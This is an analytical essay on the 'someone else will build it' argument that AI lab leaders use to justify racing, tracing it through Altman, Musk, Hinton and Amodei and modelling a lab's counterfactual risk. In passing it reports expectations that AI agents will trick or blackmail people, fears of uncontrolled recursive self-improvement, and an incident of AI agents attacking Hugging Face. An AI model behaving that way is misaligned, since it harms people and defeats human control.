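# "If we don't build it, someone else will": the replaceability argument among AI developers

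## The argument and its premises

The replaceability argument is a reason that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) give for building systems they consider dangerous. They argue that if they did not build these systems, others would. On this view, a company that stopped, delayed or slowed its work on more capable models would change little, or would make matters worse by leaving the work to less scrupulous rivals.

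The replaceability argument tries to explain why many people in the AI industry help build a technology that they think might kill everyone, when that belief seems an excellent reason not to. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) records the reply of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and stayed in his job. Because the two colleagues agreed about the danger but made opposite choices, their view of the danger cannot by itself explain either choice. The replaceability argument gives reasons for a conviction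 that the journalist Derek Thompson describes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), where he imagines a future species reading the industry's warnings and deciding that the people who wrote them had been "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed number of operations soon becomes outdated, and the law requires a yearly review of these definitions from 2027. The signatories of a voluntary safety accord with President Trump provide a rough list of the American companies at the end of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in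 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia differs from the others because it mainly sells the chips they use to train their models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not part of the accord, but they matter a lot to some versions of the argument.

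The worst catastrophe these companies' leaders have in mind is human extinction. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One feared route to extinction is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones in a loop that can accelerate until people no longer understand or control the result. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people along the way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Californian law uses a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk, which covers a single incident that kills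 or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These companies' decision to build AI despite such risks is most puzzling when the possible harm approaches extinction.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whether or not this lab takes part.
2. If this lab holds back, others will take its place.
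3. Those others are less careful.
4. A lab at the frontier can make the outcome safer.
5. So this lab should stay at the frontier.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, states nearly the whole argument in one sentence. It calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Premise 1 is a supposition in that sentence, but Amodei asserts it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, untenable. He adds that other companies would build the technology "nearly as fast", and how much slower they would be matters to the argument.

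Premises 1 and 2 sound alike, but either can be true without the other. Advanced AI might be coming anyway even if nobody fills the gap left by a lab that quits, in which case the remaining labs would get there somewhat later. Conversely, rivals might be ready to take over all of that lab's customers and researchers, and advanced AI might still not arrive soon, because governments stopped every lab or the technology proved harder than expected.

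Premise 3 combines two claims in the words "less careful". One is that the rival would risk accidents by testing less or by releasing a system it could not control. The other is that a rival who did control the system would do worse things with it. When Amodei writes about authoritarian governments, he is concerned with the second at least as much as the first. The two claims need separate evidence, since a dictatorship could take great care to keep its own machines under control.

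Labs explain premise 4 in several ways. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success pays for research that requires frontier models and for influence over policy and industry norms. Pachocki recalls that from about 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and so to influence how advanced AI affects the world. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for competition that pushes labs to match one another's safety practices.

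Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The argument also needs the premise that the safety a lab contributes under premise 4 outweighs whatever it adds to the speed and danger of the race, and the moral premise that comparing outcomes settles what the lab ought to do. And "stay at the frontier" leaves open how fast to go, so a person can accept the argument and still want everyone to move more slowly. In September 2026, Amodei called for labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models without halting training, and he made limits on that rate part of a step that requires the whole industry to coordinate.

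### Counterfactual impact

The argument relies on the idea of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if an actor acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a hospital has one nursing post and two good applicants. Anna gets the job and looks after 800 patients in her first year. If she had turned it down, Ben would have taken it and looked after about as many. Her counterfactual impact is therefore only how much better or worse she does the job than Ben would have, which is much less than 800 patients' worth of care.

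If Ben could not have started until March, Anna's impact also includes the care that patients would have missed in January and February. If Ben instead fills a vacancy at another hospital after losing this post, one more nurse is working than would have been without Anna. Similarly, a new AI lab may displace a rival, reach a result some months before one, or add another competitor to the field. The lab's impact differs in each case, and calculating a break-even point from these differences takes some arithmetic.

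### Three versions

People who say "someone else will build it" may mean any of three things, and they do not all need the same premises.

The claim that "it makes no difference" needs only premises 1 and 2. If advanced AI is coming anyway, and others would fill this lab's place, then the lab's counterfactual impact is close to zero whether or not it builds. This implies that the lab does no extra harm by building, but gives it no positive reason to build, and a reckless company can make the same argument as easily as a conscientious one. The argument also requires the replacement to be prompt and nearly complete. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons she had heard against trying to slow the technology down. One was that the effort is futile because everybody would "probably just die a few years later". She suspected that such remarks came from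 a bad mental habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

"Better us than them" needs all four premises, and it is the version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution*. It gives a lab a positive reason to build, but only if that lab is more careful than whoever would replace it. If two rival labs each claim this about the other, at most one is right. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably approach AI development with more caution and less commercial pressure, and they present Anthropic's participation as a bet made in a less ideal world.

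"Stopping makes things worse" depends on premises 2 and 3 but not on premise 4, because a lab that could not improve anyone's safety would still do damage by leaving if its successor were worse. Governments tend to use this version, with a country in place of the lab. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI "nothing else matters". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same fear among American labs, that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

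It is easy to miss when the argument shifts from companies to countries. If one American lab stops, the others can continue, so fear of what would happen if the United States stopped does not directly give that lab a reason to keep going. *The Adolescence of Technology* makes the two claims separately, saying that other companies will build the technology if one does not, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if every company in the democracies stopped. A lab that appeals to China to justify its own pace needs to explain how its restraint alone would let China get ahead.

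### Arguments that resemble it

The replaceability argument is often made alongside three other arguments for building advanced AI. Those three would still apply if only one company in the world could build the technology. The replaceability argument would not, because nobody could take that company's place.

Another argument for building AI is that the benefits justify the risk. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. This is a reason to build even without rivals. He also combines it with replaceability, writing that not building AI would either deprive humanity of these benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers. The two arguments are in some tension. If others would build the same thing nearly as fast, they would presumably deliver most of the cures nearly as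 fast too, so a lab cannot take credit for the benefits while treating the dangers as inevitable. Pachocki combines the arguments in a way that avoids this problem. The best reason he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other people's AI, a benefit that exists only because others are building it.

Another related position is that the risk is small. Anyone who believes this doesn't need the replaceability argument to justify building AI. Hubinger and Pachocki do not hold this position, and rejecting it is not unusual. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. "Better us than them" depends on the risk being considerable, since otherwise it would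 hardly matter who was careful, and on care being able to reduce it. Grace points out that if powerful AI meant near-certain death whoever built it, the existence of other builders would be no reason to race them.

That leaves money, or more broadly the prize for whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan (2026), uses a formal model to show that the prize alone can motivate a launch, even without any thought of replacing a worse rival. Two players can each launch a powerful AI. Whoever launches first takes nearly everything, and a failed launch ruins both. Because a player suffers the catastrophe no matter who caused it, the harm counts equally against launching and waiting, and cancels out. Making the catastrophe larger therefore deters no one, but sharing the prize does if the winner has to give up enough of it. A lab moved purely by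 replaceability would instead give its winnings away and keep building for as long as it expected someone less careful to launch in its place.

The motives are harder to tell apart in a real company, because under premise 4 a conscientious lab has its own reason to want revenue. Alexander notes that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before there was an industry. That counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it does little to explain why the same people went on to build. Their attitude to rules may be better evidence of their motives. A lab that builds only because others would should welcome a limit that binds them all, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down. But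 the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company can dislike a particular bill for many reasons, but opposition of this kind is easier to explain by the prize than by replaceability.

### What each premise leaves to be settled

Premise 1 depends on whether anyone else would build the technology, and how many months or years later. Premise 2 depends on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. They might speed up, carry on as before, or slow down as well, and this last possibility is usually discussed in terms of the prisoner's dilemma. If they race because they expect everyone else to, the premise is true partly because people believe it. The difficulty with premise 3 is who gets to judge, since each lab is assessing its own competitors. Premise 4 holds only if a careful lab makes the others more careful,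 and it might mainly give them one more company to beat. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion depends on whether the safety a lab adds exceeds the danger it adds, and on whether "someone else would have done it" can excuse taking part in something that might kill everyone.

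## How the founders of AI labs have put it

The replaceability argument is older than OpenAI and helped bring it about. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it in full. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

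Altman asserts premise 1 without giving a reason for it. Premise 3 is only implied, since he doesn't explain what would be wrong with Google getting there first, and the nonprofit is an early version of premise 4. Premise 2 is missing because there was no lab yet that could hold back. Altman was arguing for entering the field, not for staying in it. An existing lab has to show that rivals would fill the gap it left, while a founder has to show that the new lab will overtake the rival or change its behaviour. Otherwise the world gets Google's AI anyway, plus one more competitor. Altman had doubts about this. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that trying looked hopeless.

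### Google, and then Musk

Musk made the complaint against Google that Altman had left out. He was worried about DeepMind, the AI lab that Google had bought in 2014. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 email in which Musk wanted the new lab to make AI freely available to all, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He added that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

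When the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Musk gave a second reason. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that he testified he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk was suing a competitor when he testified, but he had told much the same story three years earlier. His two complaints, that Page would risk an accident and that DeepMind would hold too much power if it kept control of its creation, correspond to the two claims in premise 3.

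OpenAI's other founders soon made the same complaint about Musk's power. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.) For the same reason, they wrote, creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose would be a bad idea. Altman told the jury in 2026 about a "hair-raising moment" when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, and Musk said he might pass it to his children. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, seems to have understood the worry. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) quotes her suspicion that a number of people "do not want to put the future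 of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

### The versions of 2023

By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Google was no longer the obvious leader. In a blog post that February, quoted in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023), Altman warned of both a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims and "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead". Eight years earlier, he had wanted to forestall Google.

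Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, set out its reasoning in March 2023 in "Core Views on AI Safety". "Core Views" relied mostly on premise 4 and named no particular rival. The company argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so people who wanted to study those problems would need such systems. It also said that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in 2022 and at first kept it for safety research rather than releasing it.

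Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies nearly all current AI, gave the simplest version of the argument in May 2023. He had just left Google and told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was claiming that his doing the work made no difference, and did not suggest that he had been more careful than whoever would have replaced him. He was looking back on a career instead of defending a plan, which may be why he could call the argument an excuse.

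Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, made the 2015 argument again in 2023, this time with OpenAI as one of the rivals. In an April television interview reported by TheWrap, he complained that OpenAI, which he had meant as a counterweight to Google, was now closed source, for-profit and close to Microsoft, so he would try to create a "third option" that "hopefully does more good than harm". Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) notes that he had called for AI development to be stalled only weeks before. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk Wants to Build Own ChatGPT AI to Rival Microsoft and Google* (2023) dates his new company's incorporation to March, so he had already set it up by the time of the interview.

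He explained his reasons more fully on 14 July, two days after launching xAI. He said that AGI was going to happen, which left two choices, "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He thought a participant could build an alternative "hopefully better than" Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*. So he asserted premises 1 and 4, and hedged premise 3.

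Musk's main reason for thinking xAI would be better was that it would build a "maximally curious" AI, which would preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. His case depends heavily on this guess about how a superintelligence would think. He also said that xAI was freer than its rivals because it was not publicly traded and so escaped market incentives. But by April 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), SpaceX had acquired xAI and was planning to sell shares to the public. His remaining reason, that competition keeps companies honest, would apply to any new lab, even one no more careful than the existing ones.

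Musk did not use China as a reason to build AI. He doubted the common objection that regulation would let China pull ahead of the United States, because he expected China to regulate too. He had told people there that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge of the country, and he reported that the Communist Party did not want to be subservient to one.

### Anthropic's version in 2026

Dario Amodei's recent essays give the fullest account of the argument by anyone who runs a lab. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that declining to build AI might place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained why he and his colleagues had started Anthropic. Before the company existed, he writes, he faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI. He came to think that the risk depends on how developers build the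 technology, and that people were wrong to picture it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Where many actors can build powerful AI, he argues, a careful one can do a lot of good. He and his co-founders believed that the total risk from AI could be lower with Anthropic than without it.

This claim about counterfactual impact is more precise than the ones Altman and Musk made. It concerns the whole industry's risk, not just the safety of Anthropic's own models, so it could be false even if those models were the safest in the world. It also depends almost entirely on premise 4. Amodei's idea of a race to the top is that rivals will copy good practices, partly because they lose recruits to the company that has those practices. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

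Two other passages in the essay seem to conflict with that denial. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull the others up, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. So Anthropic has a reason to lead even if it isn't trying to outrun anyone. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is about who wins a race. This is consistent with the denial if he means that companies should not race each other but that democracies must stay ahead of dictatorships. In practice the same models serve in both races, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which one a given model was for.

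Amodei also writes that although he believes AI can be built safely, if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He could not promise this on the replaceability argument alone, under which stopping would always make things worse because a less careful developer would take Anthropic's place. He has given another reason for carrying on, which would have applied even without any competitors. In the September essay, he writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

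| Speaker | Date | Rival feared | Premises used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, email to Musk | May 2015 | Google | 1 stated; 3 and 4 implied |
| Musk, email to Altman | November 2015 | Google's DeepMind | 3 stated; 4 implied |
| Altman, blog post | February 2023 | An autocratic regime | 3 |
| Anthropic, "Core Views on AI Safety" | March 2023 | Nobody in particular | 1 and 4 |
| Hinton, newspaper interview | May 2023 | "Somebody else" | 1 and 2 |
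| Musk, on founding xAI | July 2023 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI with Microsoft | 1 and 4 stated; 3 hedged |
| Amodei, first essay on pacing | September 2026 | Authoritarian powers | 2 and 3 |
| Amodei, second essay on pacing | November 2026 | Authoritarian states; careless companies | 1, 3 and 4 |

The argument is named after Premise 2, but these speakers use that premise least. Hinton and Amodei used it about work already under way, while Altman and Musk did not need it to justify starting something new.

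The feared rival changes from Google to OpenAI to authoritarian states, but the conclusion stays the same. One explanation is that Google lost its commanding position and Chinese developers became serious competitors. A less flattering explanation is that people who want to build AI will find a rival to justify building it. Musk's case is the most instructive. He helped to found OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, and within eight years he thought the world needed a safer alternative to OpenAI too. He says that OpenAI changed. If so, a founder's good intentions are weak evidence of how a lab will behave once it is large and rich, which is a problem for premise 4 whichever lab relies on it, including xAI.

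### Insiders who rejected it

Some people inside the labs were not persuaded by the argument. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, he explained his decision at a meeting of nearly all its 50 or 60 employees. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the year before, testified about the meeting at the trial. Lopatto reports that Musk was concerned about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first, and that he sounded to Achiam as if he wanted to race. Achiam told him this was unsafe, because people understood so little about AGI that it would be reckless to build it before making sure it was safe. Achiam says Musk called him a "jackass", which Musk denies. At the next meeting, Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

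Achiam objected to racing, but he did not think this obliged him to leave. He is now OpenAI's "chief futurist". According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the court that the company was deeply committed to safety and that his shares in it were worth more than $10 million.

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the thread announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they are racing to get there first because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A believer in "better us than them" might put it this way, and it is close to what Amodei would deny two months later. Both men were in a position to know, but they may be describing different things, since a company can have a strategy of leading by example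 while many of its staff think of their work as a race.

Coxon objects to treating the race as settled, though he doesn't argue that the other labs are more careful than Anthropic thinks. Trying to solve alignment at speed, he writes, "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he sees other trajectories. He thinks that agreements between American labs to slow down became more feasible after AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that preventing a global race may take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asks researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Under the replaceability argument, someone who wants to stop has to show that stopping would help. Coxon in effect shifts the burden of proof to those who carry on, who would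 have to show that no other course would help.

Coxon's former colleagues mostly did not dispute the facts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who shared Coxon's view of the danger, also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Premise 4 therefore relies on work that remains to be done. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

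In a later interview carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon said that others had stayed in their jobs because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They accepted that the race was happening and concluded that the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. This is the same argument applied to an employee instead of a company. The employee takes the company's course as given, much as the company takes the industry's, and an American official may take China's. Each of them may be right that their own influence is small, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody examines whether what they all take as given could change.

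### Belief and rationalization

Nearly everyone who has made this argument has profited, or stands to profit, from acting on it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his share of OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion. Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion. Altman is a partial exception, since he told the court that his only stake is an indirect one through Y Combinator.

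The trial did not settle whether the founders meant what they said. It concerned a charity's promises, and the judge told lawyers early on that it was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge then dismissed Musk's claims. The evidence is more useful than the verdict because it includes things the founders wrote when they did not expect strangers to read them.

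The early documents suggest that the founders believed the argument. Altman wrote his email in private, before there was a company to promote, and Musk admitted in his draft of the announcement later that year that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. Musk gave about $38 million to an organisation in which he then owned nothing. People rarely make such sacrifices for a claim they don't believe. But these sacrifices came before the AI fortunes were made, and motives can change.

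Brockman's private journal from 2017 contains both motives. He wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and, Fortune (2026) reports, that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" as well as "the economics". Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was always his first goal. The journal doesn't disprove this, since he could have wanted a billion dollars and still put the mission first.

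In the email that he and Sutskever sent Musk that September, they admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because their equity seemed good enough. This is motivated reasoning, in which what people want affects what they conclude without their noticing. By their own account, they realised this only while they were weighing their final commitment. Nothing suggests that they had ever pretended to believe in the danger.

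Founders who rationalize believe their conclusions as firmly as anyone else, so it isn't much use to ask whether they are lying. They differ in what would change their minds, and one way to find that out is to see whether they accept the same argument from a competitor. Musk does badly on this test. He testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. When a lawyer asked why he had not made it a charity, he replied that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial, which is what OpenAI would say. The judge called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

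Amodei does better, at least by his own account. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. Someone who wanted only to win would keep that advantage secret. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Sacrifices like these are good evidence when outsiders can check them, as they can with Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. His sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong.

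Researchers who find the replaceability argument unconvincing are likely to leave AI labs or never join one, so the people who remain will tend to believe it whether or not it is true. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. It would be stronger evidence if a lab wrote down in advance what would make it stop, and let someone outside the company decide whether that had happened. Anthropic tried to write down such conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since changed. Without conditions set in advance and judged by an outsider, Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI depends on the judgment of people who have strong reasons, some of them admirable, to keep believing in it.

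## How to calculate the difference one lab makes

When Amodei says that the total risk from AI could be lower with Anthropic than without it, he is comparing the actual world with one in which the company never existed. Philosophers and economists worked out how to make such comparisons for a much smaller decision, the choice of a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether an idealistic graduate should work for a charity or take a lucrative job and donate most of the pay. His graduate, Sophie, would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and her replacement would save perhaps nine, so, like the nurse Anna, she would save only one more. If she took the lucrative job, nearly all the good her donations did would be extra, because whoever took that job in her place would probably give little away.

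MacAskill applied the same subtraction to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide as it would with anyone else in the job, and perhaps less, since she cares about the climate. By this reasoning, her taking the job makes nobody worse off. A lab reasons the same way when it says others would build the same AI, only less carefully. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, and the complications matter a great deal for AI labs.

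### Partial replacement

Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that whoever takes Sophie's place leaves another post open for somebody else to fill, and so on. The difference one person makes therefore depends on how many more people end up doing a kind of work because that person is willing to do it. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation Todd helped to found, treats this as a matter of supply and demand. An extra applicant pushes wages down very slightly, so employers create some new jobs and some other workers leave for different fields. The newcomer adds half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly to the wage, and three quarters of a job if employers respond three times as strongly as workers.

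An extra worker adds close to zero jobs where a cap fixes the number of posts, as with training places for British doctors. The figure is close to one where an employer takes everybody who is good enough, which Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls threshold hiring. Paul Christiano argued in reply that even then an extra worker displaces somebody, because employers gradually raise their standards as a field fills up. In the same discussion, Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

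80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology. The organisation had sometimes suggested in its early days that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Todd now wrote that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm" and nobody knows how much smaller the true impact is.

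Labs probably replace one another only in part. A new lab hires researchers, buys chips and raises money that would otherwise have gone partly to its rivals, so the rivals do somewhat less. But its demand also raises salaries and chip prices, which draws more people and factories into the field. The total amount of AI development therefore grows by some fraction of what the new lab does. That fraction is probably more than zero but less than one, so someone who says "they'd build it anyway" likely understates the lab's effect, and someone who blames the lab for everything it builds likely overstates it.

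### The break-even point

A simple formula shows what a careful lab has to weigh before it joins the race. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose that whichever lab first builds a sufficiently powerful AI determines whether humanity survives it. Five quantities then matter:

- q is the chance that the careful lab arrives first, if it joins.
- r is the risk of catastrophe if a rival arrives first.
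- c is the risk if the careful lab arrives first.
- s is the amount by which the careful lab's example lowers its rivals' risk.
- d is the risk added to everyone by the acceleration effect, the extra speed that one more competitor brings to the whole field.

If the careful lab stays out, the risk is simply r. If it joins, the risk is

qc + (1 − q)(r − s) + d

The first term covers the futures in which the careful lab wins. The second covers those in which a rival wins anyway, having learned something from the careful lab's example. The acceleration effect applies to both. Subtracting this from r shows that joining lowers the total risk only if

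q(r − c) + (1 − q)s > d

Suppose the careful lab has a 25% chance of arriving first, the risk is 30% if a rival arrives first and 20% if the careful lab does, and the lab's example changes nothing, so s is zero. The lab's benefit is then 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the ten-point difference in risk. If its presence adds one point of risk by hurrying everyone, the total falls from 30% to 28.5%. If it adds four points, the total rises to 31.5%, even though the lab is a third less dangerous than its rivals. The lab breaks even if it adds 2.5 points of risk. If s is one point, the break-even rises to 3.25, because the lab's example also reduces risk in the three quarters of cases where a rival wins.

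| Change to the example | Largest d at which joining still helps (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| q falls to 10% | 1.0 |
| q rises to 50% | 5.0 |
| r rises to 40% | 5.0 |
| c rises to 25% | 1.25 |
| c falls to 10% | 5.0 |
| s is 1 point | 3.25 |
| s is 5 points | 6.25 |
| s is −1 point, because rivals cut corners to keep up | 1.75 |

The two risks, r and c, matter only through the difference between them. A lab therefore can't strengthen its case by stressing how dangerous AI is, unless it also shows that AI would be more dangerous in the hands of whoever would have come first without it. If a careful lab mostly takes the lead from the next most careful one, it reduces the risk by much less than a comparison with the most reckless lab would suggest. And because c is usually the lab's own estimate, it is easy to set too low. If r is 30% and the lab believes c is 20% when it is really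 25%, the lab overestimates the benefit by a factor of two.

In the example, making the lab itself one point safer lowers the total risk by a quarter of a point, and making its rivals one point safer lowers it by three quarters. A point of acceleration raises it by a full point, because the added danger is the same whoever wins. So the answer depends mainly on the lab's effects on everyone else, which are d (the risk it adds by speeding up the field) and s (how much safer it makes its rivals). If the lab has little chance of arriving first, almost nothing else matters, and joining helps only if s is greater than d. If it is almost certain to win, s hardly matters, and joining helps only if the lab is safer than its rivals by more than d.

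Grace found something similar with a more elaborate model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, the rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than the careful player to misuse a success. The careful player can also put everything into speed and have an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety and have no chance. It does best by choosing safety, because the model assumes that half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a win by a rival with that much safety work is better than its own win with none. This result depends on how much of the work carries over, and Grace concludes more broadly that the answer is sensitive to many inputs within plausible ranges.

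### What a few months are worth

Leaving out d would repeat the mistake Grace noticed, which is to treat a delay as no delay. People can use the time before powerful AI arrives to do safety research, pass laws and prepare defences. Estimating d therefore requires estimating how many months sooner powerful AI arrives because of the lab, and how much risk each lost month adds.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued about the number of months with a reader in 2023. He had published a playbook for reducing the risk from AI, and one of its four main plays was a successful, careful lab. He had reservations about that play because labs can do almost unlimited harm and because, until their systems become truly dangerous, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to do good later. The reader thought he had still underrated the damage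 such a lab does by intensifying the race.

The reader was sceptical of any argument that others would have done the same bad thing anyway, because such arguments assume too much certainty about what would have happened. An additional serious competitor encourages further investment and shows others that they can compete too, and these effects are hard to foresee. The reader also denied that many labs were near the frontier, since hardly anyone at that point could match OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken its time. The reader's rough guess was that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

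Karnofsky agreed that the effect was real but thought it was small in a field with many players. He argued that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Without the release, he said, research would have continued in private, and the established labs already had enough money to work at close to full speed. If ChatGPT had come out later, politicians would also have noticed the danger later. The reader replied that early products attract money, chips and talent, so a gain of a few months would compound. Karnofsky could not see how moving each step forward by three months could move the whole process forward by more than three.

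Karnofsky draws a good distinction between a product and the technology behind it, and the reader's estimate was only a guess. But the reader was right to ask who the others were, because "someone else would have done it" is a claim about particular organisations, and in early 2023 there were few candidates. Karnofsky also had a personal stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has since joined the company.

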